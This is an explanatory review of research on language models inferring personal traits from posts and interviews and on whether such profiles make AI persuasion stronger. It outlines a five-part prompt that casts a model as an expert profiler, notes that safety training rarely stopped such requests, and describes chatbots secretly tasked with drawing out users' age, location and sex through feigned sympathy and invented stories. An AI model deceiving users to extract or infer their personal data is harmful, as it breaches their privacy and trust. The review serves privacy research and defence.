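# Inferring personal traits from conversation and the value of microtargeted AI persuasion

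## Profiles, personalised messages and how persuasion is measured

Attribute inference means working out a fact about a person, such as age, home city or political leaning, from text that does not state it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are good at this. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay on AI and elections from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that GPT-4 can guess a Reddit user's location and occupation from ordinary posts. A profile is the set of attributes, stated or inferred, that a system holds about one person. A personalised message is tailored to its recipient's profile, which in politics is called microtargeting, while a generic message is meant to persuade anyone.

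Generic messages from AI systems persuade people, so it is not obvious that profiles will make steering easier, though many people fear they will. Steering here means moving people's beliefs or actions toward an end that the AI system or its controller has set.

### Cambridge Analytica

Fear of personalised persuasion predates chatbots. By 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, was running a Facebook app that combined a personality quiz with a record of each user's likes. About 300,000 people used the app, which also collected data on their Facebook friends. Facebook estimated that it gathered data on up to 87 million people in all. Kogan modelled the personality traits of both users and friends, and his company then supplied data on roughly 30 million US voters to SCL, a political consultancy that operated mostly under the name Cambridge Analytica. SCL matched the personality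 scores to voter files and consumer records and looked for groups of similar people whom campaigns could target with adverts. These details come from a closing letter to Parliament from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020).

The row over Cambridge Analytica broke out in 2018, and the firm shut down soon afterwards. Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica Not Involved In Brexit Vote, Watchdog Concludes* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission approved a $5 billion fine for Facebook a year later. In *Elizabeth Denham on the conclusion of the ICO's investigation*, Denham (2020), then the UK Information Commissioner, wrote that the use of people's information had become a "dinner table topic" and the subject of a television drama and a Netflix documentary.

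The investigators found that the firm's work was more ordinary than its reputation. The firm claimed in its marketing to have over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought might be exaggerated, and it did most of its modelling with common software that anyone could download. The models had some success with people whose data had been used to train them, but the ICO judged that accuracy was "likely much lower" for anyone else, and some of the firm's own staff had doubts. The ICO could not determine which parts of any campaign, if any, had used Kogan's data. It was investigating how the firm handled data, not whether adverts changed votes. The affair is therefore good evidence that a company can build profiles of millions of people, but very little evidence of what such profiles are worth.

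### What has to hold for a profile to matter

Cambridge Analytica's sales pitch depended on a chain of conditions, and the same chain applies to language models. For a profile to help someone steer people through the wording of a message, all of these must be true:

1. The system infers the person's traits correctly.
2. Those traits change which message works best on that person.
3. The system can write the better-suited message.
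4. The message, once it arrives, moves a belief or an action.

A generic message needs only the last of these. AI persuasion could therefore be strong while profiling adds next to nothing.

Much of the scholarly doubt about microtargeting concerns whether people's traits change which message works best on them, which researchers call treatment effect heterogeneity. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, cite research finding that such differences are rare and that a persuasive political message sways people of all kinds in broadly similar ways. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 design choices, such as whether to tell a story or whether to stress gains or losses. The choice made little difference on average,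 and specifying the conditions under which one option should win did not make its advantage dependable. Most of these choices concern a message's form, so the review is less relevant to a language model's ability to change which arguments it makes.

To write a better message for a reader profiled as a 60-year-old Republican, a model must also predict what such readers find convincing. Hackenburg and Margetts suspect that models may reduce a group's range of opinion to its most common view, and so write something stereotyped or off-putting.

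A profile can also be used for audience selection, which means choosing whom to approach, or when, without changing the message. This can help even if the same message works best for everyone, as long as some people are easier to persuade than others. AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that placed Facebook adverts for several campaigns, targeted some of the adverts at voters by category of "persuadability", according to the ICO. The right audience depends on the aim. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with a total of 14,779 UK adults. AI models tried to persuade some of them to sign real petitions, while a control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The persuasive conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, and changed actions mainly among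 people who already did.

A profile can also help build trust over repeated contact. A user may come to rely on an assistant that remembers their job, family and worries, whatever it recommends. Few experiments test this, since most pair strangers for a few minutes. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested part of the idea with 407 people in a fictional scenario, where an AI assistant argued against expert recommendations. Trust predicted both persuasion and reliance on the assistant, but neither tailoring the assistant to the user's context nor making it warmer had a detectable effect through trust. The question remains mostly open, because a fictional scenario is very different from months of daily use.

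### Testing an inference

For attributes with a definite answer, such as home city, researchers report accuracy, the share of guesses that are right. Accuracy means little unless it is compared with the score from always guessing the most common answer. On a forum where 70% of users are men, a program that always answers "male" is 70% accurate without using any information about individual users. The same system will also score higher if the test requires only one of three guesses to be right, or accepts any age within ten years.

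Psychologists score people on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), so a test of how well a system infers personality measures the correlation, r, between the predicted and measured scores. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means the two sets of scores line up perfectly and 0 means there is no linear relation between them. Middling values are less impressive than they sound. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, r = 0.3 means that a person whom the system places in the more extraverted half of the population belongs there about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

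The true answers used to score a model's guesses can come from the people themselves, who state their age or fill in a personality questionnaire. They can also come from an annotator who reads the same posts as the model and writes down a best guess. In that case, a high score means that the model agrees with a careful reader, who may be wrong about the writer. A fair test also needs people whose data was not used in training. Cambridge Analytica's models probably did much worse on such people.

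### A persuasion experiment

The remaining conditions call for an experiment on people. Here is an invented one. A city wants to raise support for a new tram line. Half its residents are commuters and half are retired, and the campaign has two leaflets, one about faster journeys and one about quieter streets. Researchers assign 4,000 residents at random to four groups of 1,000:

- The control group reads something unrelated.
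- The generic group gets the faster-journeys leaflet, which works best on average.
- The personalised group gets faster journeys if commuting and quieter streets if retired.
- The mismatched group gets the reverse.

Everyone then rates their support for the tram from 0 to 100.

Because participants were assigned to groups at random, any systematic difference between the groups comes from the leaflets. A leaflet's persuasive effect is its group's average minus the control group's average, in percentage points.

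| Group | Average support | Persuasive effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50 | – | – |
| Generic | 56 | 6 | 3.8 to 8.2 |
| Personalised | 57 | 7 | 4.8 to 9.2 |
| Mismatched | 54.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 to 6.7 |

If the experiment were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting 95% confidence intervals would contain the true effect. The intervals here assume that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. None of the three intervals includes zero, so all three ways of handing out leaflets worked. Personalisation added 7 − 6 = 1 point, with an interval from −1.2 to 3.2, so the profile might have helped, done nothing or hurt a little.

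If the personalised group is compared with the mismatched group instead, the gap is 2.5 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 4.7, which is statistically significant. This supports the claim that matching matters, but it doesn't help a campaign that already has a good generic leaflet, because it doesn't show that personalised messages would do better. Hackenburg and Margetts ran all four arms with messages from GPT-4. On support for NATO, their personalised messages clearly beat mismatched ones but still did worse than the generic message. This may be partly because mismatched messages put people off. In the donation appeals tested in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), mismatched messages consistently did worst, while personalised messages beat generic ones in only one of two studies.

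The extra point in the tram example comes entirely from differences in how the two groups respond. Suppose the faster-journeys leaflet moves commuters by 8 points and retired people by 4, while the quieter-streets leaflet moves them by 5 and 6. The generic effect is then the average of 8 and 4, which is 6 points, and the personalised effect is the average of 8 and 6, which is 7. If the quieter-streets leaflet moved retired people by only 3 points, the faster-journeys leaflet would work better for both groups, and the profile would not help in choosing the wording. It would still help in choosing the audience, because the faster-journeys leaflet moves commuters twice as far as retired people.

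Wrong guesses also reduce the gain. With the original numbers, if the system sorts people correctly with probability p and acts on every guess, the personalised effect is 7p + 4.5(1 − p). At p = 0.6, which is about the accuracy a correlation of 0.3 gives, the effect is 6, the same as the generic leaflet's.

In this example, each group would need about 9,800 people for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. If researchers also ask for opinions beforehand and adjust for them, they need fewer people: about 3,500 per group if the earlier and later ratings correlate at 0.8. Few experiments on personalisation come near that size, which is one reason their results disagree.

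### Better than a human, or better without the profile?

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. The odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher (interval 26.0% to 160.7%) when they debated GPT-4 with this data than when they debated a human without it. This is a change in odds, not percentage points, so even odds would become 1.812 to 1. At those odds, GPT-4 would be the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time, excluding ties.

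That comparison changes both the debater and the profile, so isolating the profile's effect requires comparing GPT-4 with the profile to GPT-4 without it. The original paper reported a significant difference between these two conditions, with p = 0.04 (p is the probability of a gap at least this large if the profile made no difference). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) then reported a calculation error in *Author Correction*. The corrected figure is a 48.7% rise in the odds, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6% and p = 0.07. That interval includes both a large benefit and no benefit.

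An AI can also be more persuasive than people without using a profile. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) told models to argue by supplying information, and the models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did (interval 3.1 to 6.1). None of the experimental conditions varied what the AI knew about the person, so the result is not evidence that profiling makes AI more persuasive.

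### Ratings, opinions and actions

Many studies ask people how persuasive a message seems instead of measuring whether it changed their attitudes. These ratings are easy to collect, and *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, put their correlation with attitudes at 0.41. But *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) argues that such correlations cannot show which of two messages would do better, which is what a campaigner wants to know. People who already like trams, for example, will rate a pro-tram leaflet highly and also report liking trams afterwards, which produces a correlation even if the leaflet changed nobody's mind. Personalisation makes this worse, because readers tend to rate a message highly when it echoes their outlook. According to *Don't Panic Yet*, studies that use ratings find much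 larger effects than studies that measure attitudes after the message.

Changing someone's opinion also doesn't guarantee that they will act on it. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type. A combination's effect on support for a petition was almost uncorrelated with its effect on signing (r = 0.05). In their second study, an information-heavy prompt was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for collecting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the best strategy.

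Older research on persuasive messages suggests otherwise. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* drew on 317 studies and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The petition result is a good reason to measure behaviour directly, but it is weak evidence that opinion and behaviour are unrelated, because a near-zero correlation from only 15 data points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55.

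The measured effect also depends on when participants are surveyed. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the AI's effect in the contest with debaters had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when participants were surveyed again five to ten months later.

### Two expectations

People who expect profiling to make AI persuasion much stronger have a reasonable case. Tech Policy Press' *Study Suggests We Should Worry About Political Microtargeting Powered by Generative AI* lays it out: software can infer traits, including the Big Five, from what people do online; messages that match those traits have persuaded better in some experiments; and generative AI removes the labour that once made tailoring expensive. On this view, what Cambridge Analytica was selling could work, but the tools for it did not yet exist. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, add the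 more abstract argument that a system with a profile can do everything a system without one can, and more, so disappointing results may only mean that nobody has yet learned to personalise well. This is true of the best possible system, but it doesn't establish how large the gain would be, and an actual system can use a profile badly enough to do worse than a generic message.

Sceptics have different doubts. *Don't Panic Yet* doubts mass persuasion in general. It argues that voters' loyalties form early and run deep, data about them is patchy and goes stale, reaching them costs money even when writing to them costs nothing, and campaigns often leave the targeting tools they have unused. Other researchers find that AI persuades people quite well and doubt only that using a profile adds much. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025)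 estimates from experiments with 76,977 people that personalisation adds 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect. If a generic argument is nearly as persuasive as a personalised one, keeping one's age and politics from a chatbot gives little protection against being persuaded.

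## Tests of inferring age, place and income from public posts

Keeping facts about oneself from a language model is harder than it sounds, because ordinary posts contain clues to them. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, give the example of a forum user complaining about an intersection on the way to work: "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". The comment names no city. But drivers make hook turns, which are right turns from the left-hand lane, mainly in Melbourne, and GPT-4 guessed Melbourne. (Staab and colleagues made up the comment to protect real users, but kept it close to ones they had found.)

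Getting a model to make such guesses takes no training data and little skill. The prompt has five parts:

1. An opening instruction tells the model to act as an expert investigator with years of experience in online profiling.
2. The prompt proposes a guessing game and pastes in one person's comments, each with its date.
3. It lists the attributes to guess. For some of them it also lists the permitted answers, such as five income bands running from no income to over $150,000 a year.
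4. It asks the model to reason step by step about both the content and the language of the comments.
5. It asks for three guesses per attribute, best guess first.

Inferring location from the hook turn takes general knowledge, but other guesses require more reasoning. Someone who remembers watching the 1969 moon landing in first grade was about six that year, so the date of the comment gives their approximate age when they wrote it. Safety training rarely stopped the models from answering. Google's models refused 10.7% of these requests, Anthropic's 2.8% and Meta's none.

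### The PersonalReddit test

To measure how often models guess correctly, Staab and colleagues built PersonalReddit, a dataset of 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. Two of the researchers spent a week reading the profiles and recording what they could establish about eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They also scored, from 1 to 5, how certain they were of each answer and how hard it was to work out. The team then ran nine models on the same comments.

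GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time, and at least one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. The smallest model, a version of Meta's Llama 2, scored 51%. The human labelling took 112 hours, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour, while GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20. Unlike GPT-4, the human labellers could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web in hard cases.

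The models might have memorized these posts during training. To check, the researchers gave them the first part of each of 720 longer comments and asked for the rest. The models reproduced almost nothing except well-known jokes, common links and similar text.

### What the 85% covers

The 85.5% is a share of only those facts about the users that two careful readers could establish. Staab and colleagues scored the labels with a certainty of at least 3 out of 5, which left 1,066 of the original 1,184. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible facts, so the test covered about a quarter of them.

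| Attribute | Labels scored (at most 520) | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

GPT-4 was right about the income of 25 people out of 520. Nobody knows how it would have done on the 480 without a usable income label, but presumably worse, since human readers had found too little evidence to label them. The easier attributes also raise the overall accuracy figure. Sex and relationship status make up 42% of the labels, and the unweighted average across the eight attributes is 81%.

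The comments weren't typical of Reddit either. The researchers took them from 381 forums, picked because people there were likely to reveal personal attributes, such as forums for particular cities, mothers and bald men. Some labels hardly needed inference. The labellers gave 311 of the 1,184 labels the lowest difficulty score, and the example for that level includes a writer who mentions having a master's degree. Only 89 labels were in the two hardest levels.

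To check the labels, a second researcher labelled about a quarter of the data. The two researchers agreed on 222 of 246 confident labels, and most of their disagreements were small, such as one choosing Boston and the other Massachusetts. GPT-4 scored 92.7% on the labels they agreed on, but their agreement doesn't prove that those labels are true.

Staab and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on data from a 2018 competition in guessing the sex of Twitter users, where the correct answers did not come from the researchers' own reading. Given 100 tweets per person, GPT-4 correctly guessed the sex of 1,715 of 1,900 users, or 90%. Half the users were women, so always giving the same answer would score 50%. The best specialised program in the competition scored 82%, on a different sample of users.

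The missing facts probably matter more to a persuader than the wrong ones. In the tram example, a campaign that sorted 85% of residents correctly would gain 0.6 points over the generic leaflet, compared with 1 point if it made no mistakes. If it could sort only a quarter of residents and sent everyone else the generic leaflet, the average gain would shrink to 0.16 points.

Coverage is much better for people who post a lot. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, profiled Reddit users who had written an average of 857 posts and comments each, and extracted about 86 attributes per person. One user gave a clue to his height by worrying about whether he would fit in a small sports car. Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of the inferred attributes and judged nearly all correct, but they had no independent record of the users' actual traits.

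### Newer models and better answers

PersonalReddit is too sensitive to publish, so other researchers can't test their systems on it. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) built a public substitute, SynthPAI, in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*. They had GPT-4 invent 300 people, then had language models write 7,823 comments as those people in 103 discussion threads. The models were told to write in character but not to state the person's attributes outright. When 40 human judges tried to tell these comments from real ones, they were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance.

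Every writer in SynthPAI has a known profile, so the dataset can also be used to check how accurate human readers are. People's labels, based on the comments, matched the true profile 83% of the time. If the PersonalReddit labellers were wrong at a similar rate, some of GPT-4's answers on that dataset were marked correct because they matched a wrong label. Yukhymenko and colleagues then dropped the SynthPAI labels that didn't match the profiles, so scores on SynthPAI, like those on PersonalReddit, apply only to facts that a reader can work out. GPT-4 scored 76% on the remaining labels.

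Du and colleagues used SynthPAI to compare GPT-4 with GPT-5, and to compare the plain prompt with AutoProfiler, their system of four cooperating agents. One agent plans the work, one fetches posts, one extracts attributes, and one resolves contradictions between them. These are the percentages of correct guesses:

| Attribute | GPT-4, plain prompt | GPT-5, plain prompt | GPT-5, AutoProfiler |
|---|---|---|---|
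| Sex | 92.8 | 93.2 | 95.7 |
| Place of birth | 88.0 | 89.4 | 94.8 |
| Location | 80.0 | 84.5 | 89.7 |
| Relationship status | 79.2 | 81.5 | 92.5 |
| Occupation | 73.9 | 78.2 | 97.5 |
| Education | 73.0 | 75.2 | 83.5 |
| Age | 69.4 | 71.9 | 84.8 |
| Income | 66.7 | 68.4 | 78.9 |

The newer model gained at most 4.5 points on any attribute, while the agents gained up to 19. But the agents' gain may not be reliable. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on SynthPAI with GPT-4o and found nearly equal results, 88.7% for the plain prompt and 88.3% for AutoProfiler.

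Percentages from different papers are hard to compare. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, also gave GPT-4o the SynthPAI comments with a version of the plain prompt. They measured 70.6% accuracy, 18 points below Khan and colleagues' figure for the same model and dataset. The gap is probably due to scoring, since Khan and colleagues used a filtered set of 700 labels and accepted the right country when the label was a city, or an age range that contained the true age.

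Probably the best test on real people also comes from Khan and colleagues. Some Reddit users display their age and sex in a tag beside their username, so the correct answers come from the users themselves. The researchers took 93,591 comments from 208 such users and removed the comments that stated age or sex directly. The plain prompt was right 92.1% of the time, although seven users had written too much for the model to process at once. GraphProfiler, which first turns a user's posts into a network of linked facts, was right 84.6% of the time but could process all 208 users. The test covered only two attributes and the scoring was lenient, but it largely answers the objection that models' inferences merely match human guesses.

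In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) trained simple classifiers on Reddit comments from the same collection. Even these crude methods predicted sex, country and being under 25 better than always guessing the most common answer. Personality type was harder to predict. The researchers chose the most promising combinations of forum and trait beforehand, so their results are weak evidence of how well these methods would work on an average comment.

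### Drawing clues out by asking

A chatbot can ask people questions, whereas someone analysing public posts has only what people happened to write. Staab and colleagues built a chatbot whose stated task was to be good company and whose hidden task was to find out the user's age, sex and place of residence. It told a made-up story from its own life, then asked an innocent-sounding question about a topic such as local traffic, favourite beers or childhood memories. Before each reply, it wrote private notes on what it had learned so far and what the user's next answer might reveal.

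Over 224 conversations, GPT-4's first guesses were right 59.2% of the time (60.3% for location, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex). The users were simulated, because the researchers thought it unethical to try this on real people. GPT-4 also played the users, as 20 invented characters told to be specific and personal but never to reveal the three attributes in an obvious way. The experiment therefore measured how well one copy of GPT-4 could draw clues out of another. Real people might be more guarded, or they might state such details openly.

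In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 real people to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three language models with four sets of instructions. One set was the default. With the other three, they told the chatbot to ask for personal information openly, to give something useful before asking, or to build rapport by offering sympathy, telling short stories about other people and promising confidentiality.

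The chatbots that sought information got significantly more of it than the ordinary ones. The sympathetic approach worked best, and participants rated its privacy risk about as low as the ordinary chatbot's. Zhan and colleagues measured what people disclosed, not what a model could infer from their answers, so their trial doesn't confirm the 59.2%. It does suggest that a chatbot may often not need to infer personal traits, because it can get people to disclose them.

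Clues about a user can also build up over repeated conversations with a chatbot, as *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) points out. Tests on real ChatGPT histories, covered in a later section, are a better guide to what ordinary use reveals.

### Why removing names and places leaves the clues

One defence is to delete words that reveal personal details before posting. Staab and colleagues tested this with a commercial tool from Microsoft's Azure service, set to blank out locations, people, organisations, events, dates, ages, numbers and sums of money. GPT-4 still inferred location correctly about 55% of the time, down from about 86%, after the tool had removed every place name it could find.

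The tool works by recognising names and numbers, so it helps most when the text states the attribute. It cut GPT-4's accuracy from 85.0% to 43.9% on the easiest labels, but only from 77.9% to 64.2% on labels of medium difficulty. Some clues to location are not place names. The paper's examples include "hook turn" and the slang in a complaint about people in hawker centres, which points to Singapore. A tool that removed every word hinting at a place would have to recognise such hints as well as GPT-4 does, and it would leave much less of the text.

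Long histories are even harder to clean, because many posts contain hints of the same fact. GraphProfiler records which posts it bases each guess on, and for the Reddit users with tags these were typically about 3% of the person's posts. Khan and colleagues took 30 users whose attributes the system had guessed correctly, deleted the posts it had cited, and ran it again. It was still right 73.3% of the time, compared with 88.3% when they deleted the same number of posts at random. So the cited posts mattered, but the other posts usually contained enough to reach the same answer.

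With enough of these clues, a system can work out who someone is. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, handles and links, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases, and mostly declined to guess in the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

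Lermen and colleagues warn that these people were much easier to find than most pseudonymous users, since they had never tried to hide. They also think that a skilled investigator could find the same clues, and that the main change is the cost. For persuasion, a name can be more useful than a list of guessed traits, because it connects the posts to existing records, such as the voter files that SCL used.

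### Rewriting the text

Rewording text to hide the writer's attributes works better than blanking words out. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a language model guesses the writer's attributes, the text is edited to block the guess, and the process repeats. In tests with 13 models, this method protected privacy better than commercial tools and kept the text more useful. In a study with 50 people, participants also preferred its results.

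Yan and colleagues refined the approach by also giving the editing model the words that most influenced the guess and the reasoning behind it. On SynthPAI, their method cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.6% to 33.9%, while the earlier method cut it to 41.9%. On a small set of real Reddit comments, their method cut accuracy from 78.6% to 30.0%.

The rewriting also makes the text duller. In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, a writer recalls being obsessed with Sean Connery's James Bond as a teenager and finding it hard to picture "a bloke in Montreal" in the part. The rewritten version mentions only the fondness of "a person in a city" for "famous movies". The defence worked, because the model now predicts that the writer is a woman, but readers can no longer tell that the post was about James Bond.

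Yan and colleagues also tried adding a string of characters to the unchanged text to make a model refuse to answer. Finding such a string requires access to the model's internal probabilities, so they could do this only for models that anyone can download. On one of these, Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy dropped from 57.1% to zero. But when the researchers had GPT-4o clean up the text first, as an attacker might, accuracy rose to 33.9%. Users also can't know in advance which model someone will run on their posts.

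### Can people tell what they are giving away?

A survey of 240 Americans suggests that people mostly can't tell which personal attributes a language model could infer from a text. Wang, Peddinti and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed each participant four short texts from SynthPAI and asked which of eight attributes a model could infer. Each text revealed exactly one, although participants didn't know that. On average they spotted it 48% of the time, when random answers would have scored 40%. Location was the easiest to spot, at 67%, and occupation the hardest, at 21%. Participants also often suspected attributes that the text did not reveal, so they could not have worked out which words to change just by being wary.

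The researchers then told participants the attribute and asked them to rewrite the text to hide it. This worked 28% of the time. ChatGPT, given the same information and a simple prompt, succeeded 50% of the time. Rescriber, a privacy tool that looks for explicit personal details, succeeded at most 24% of the time, even counting only the texts in which it found something to change.

One text described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of the Residenz, a palace in Munich. ChatGPT's rewrite replaced the name with "a famous palace" but kept the monarch and the ornate halls, and the model still inferred Munich. A participant's rewrite, which described a "local ghost story spot" haunted by "an executed man", prevented the model from inferring the location.

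Wang and colleagues sorted 124 of the rewrites by strategy. Most people paraphrased, and only 37% of those rewrites worked, because a paraphrase tends to keep the clue. Making the text vaguer worked 71% of the time, using more general terms 67%, and cutting words 63%. They deliberately chose similar numbers of successes and failures, so these rates are too high for rewrites in general, but the ranking of strategies is still informative. Participants also knew which attribute to hide, which people rarely know when they post.

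## Tests of inferring personality from writing and interviews

Personality is harder to infer from text than age or home city. Someone who complains about a hook turn almost certainly drives in Melbourne, but a reader can't tell from a single phrase whether someone is conscientious. Conscientious and careless people both meet some deadlines and miss others. To tell them apart, a reader would need to know how often each happens, but sees only the occasions the writer chose to mention.

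The correct answer is also less certain, because it is a questionnaire score, and short questionnaires are imprecise. On one common short questionnaire, the BFI-10, people rate from 1 to 5 how well each of ten statements describes them, such as "is reserved" and "is outgoing, sociable". There are two statements for each Big Five trait. Psychologists call a questionnaire's precision its reliability, which is roughly the correlation to expect between people's scores on it and their scores on a second, equivalent set of questions.

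When the measure of a trait is unreliable, a model's inferences look less accurate than they are. If the measurement errors are random, the measured correlation equals the correlation with the underlying trait multiplied by the square root of the measure's reliability. With a reliability of 0.5, a perfect model would reach a correlation of only 0.71, and a measured correlation of 0.26 would correspond to a true one of 0.37.

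### Facebook posts

*Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* (Peters and Matz, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,000 adults who had used myPersonality, a Facebook quiz app that ran from 2007 to 2012 and was separate from Kogan's. All had completed a 100-question personality test and written at least 200 status updates. The models read each person's latest 200 updates, about 3,400 words, in batches of 20. They rated the writer from 1 to 5 on each trait, with no examples to learn from.

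The ratings correlated with people's own scores at 0.27 on average for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4. GPT-4 did best on openness (0.33), extraversion (0.32) and agreeableness (0.32), and slightly worse on neuroticism (0.29) and conscientiousness (0.26). Older programs, trained on Facebook text from people with known scores, had averaged 0.37. So the language models were no more accurate than earlier methods, but they could be used without first collecting thousands of questionnaires.

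For 68 of these users, Facebook friends had also filled in a short questionnaire about them. The friends' ratings correlated with the users' self-ratings at 0.30, about the same as GPT-4's ratings did. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the models weren't missing something obvious to people who knew the writer.

Accuracy differed somewhat by gender and age. Both models made larger errors for men than for women on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, while GPT-4 made larger errors for women on extraversion. GPT-3.5 also made larger errors for older users on openness and conscientiousness, but GPT-4's errors did not differ by age. Both models rated women as more conscientious and extraverted than men, although the users' own answers did not differ significantly by gender. These biases affected the level of the ratings more than their order, since the correlations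 were about equally strong for men and women, and for older and younger users.

Newer models did no better on newer posts. Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro two years of posts from 1,214 Italian Facebook users, about 94 posts each. They asked each model ten times per year of posts and averaged the answers. Even with both models and both years combined, correlations with questionnaire scores ranged from 0.13 for neuroticism to 0.23 for extraversion. The questionnaire had only two questions per trait, and correcting for its imprecision raised the correlations to between 0.18 and 0.31.

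The two models' personality estimates correlated with each other at 0.58 to 0.83, much more than with the users' descriptions of themselves. The models were apparently using the same signals in the posts, and those signals matched the self-descriptions only loosely. Adding a third similar model would probably not help much.

### Interviews

People reveal more about themselves in an interview than in a status update. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used recorded interviews with 518 American adults, who each spoke for about 15 minutes. The recordings came from five earlier studies of stress, whose participants included firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people who had been through an injury or trauma, and first-year students. Interviewers asked about the previous day and then about difficult and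 happy experiences. Participants filled in the BFI-10 in the same session.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, read the transcripts and rate each speaker. Its ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.25 for conscientiousness, 0.13 for agreeableness, 0.07 for neuroticism, 0.04 for extraversion and 0.02 for openness. Telling it to reason step by step did not help. The researchers also trained smaller models on most of the interviews and tested them on the rest. These models produced the highest correlation in the study, 0.255 for openness.

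Extraversion was among the easiest traits to infer from Facebook, but it could barely be inferred from these transcripts. Zhu and colleagues suspect this is because the transcripts contain one person talking, with no social interaction to observe. The topics may matter too, since it is hard to tell whether someone likes parties from their description of a frightening fire.

There was some reason to think these results understated what models can do. In an overlapping analysis of the same interviews, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025, *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*) deleted punctuation and common words from the transcripts before giving them to the models. Their standard list of common words includes "not", so "I was not nervous" would become "nervous". But GPT-5 mini did even worse when the team later gave it the transcripts in conversational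 form, with the interviewer's questions included. Its best correlation was 0.16, for conscientiousness, and its correlations for openness, extraversion and neuroticism were slightly negative (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026, *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*).

### What a correlation of 0.26 means for one person

Suppose that a model's estimates of extraversion correlate at 0.26 with people's questionnaire scores, and that both follow a bell curve. The chance that the model puts someone on the correct side of the average is then

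1/2 + arcsin(0.26)/π = 0.584.

The model would classify 584 of 1,000 people correctly, 84 more than a coin flip would. In the tram example, that is too few for targeting to beat the generic leaflet.

Suppose the model rates Maria one standard deviation above average for extraversion, higher than 84% of people. Extraversion scores in the interview data averaged 3.03 on the five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.09. The best prediction of Maria's score is therefore 3.03 + 0.26 × 1.09, or 3.31, with a 95% range of about 2.1 points either way, which covers almost the whole scale. Without the model, the best prediction would be 3.03, also with a range of about 2.1 points either way.

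Maria has a 61% chance of being above average. The chance would be 70% for someone the model rates two standard deviations above average, but only about one person in 44 gets a rating that high.

Asking people about their personality works better than inferring it. In the interview sample, the BFI-10's reliability ranged from 0.43 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness. A second pair of similar questions about a trait would therefore put people on the same side of the average as the first pair between 64% and 74% of the time. Answering all ten questions takes about a minute. Inference has the advantage of not requiring the person's cooperation or knowledge, which matters if people would refuse to answer or wonder why someone was asking.

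### Chatbots that ask questions

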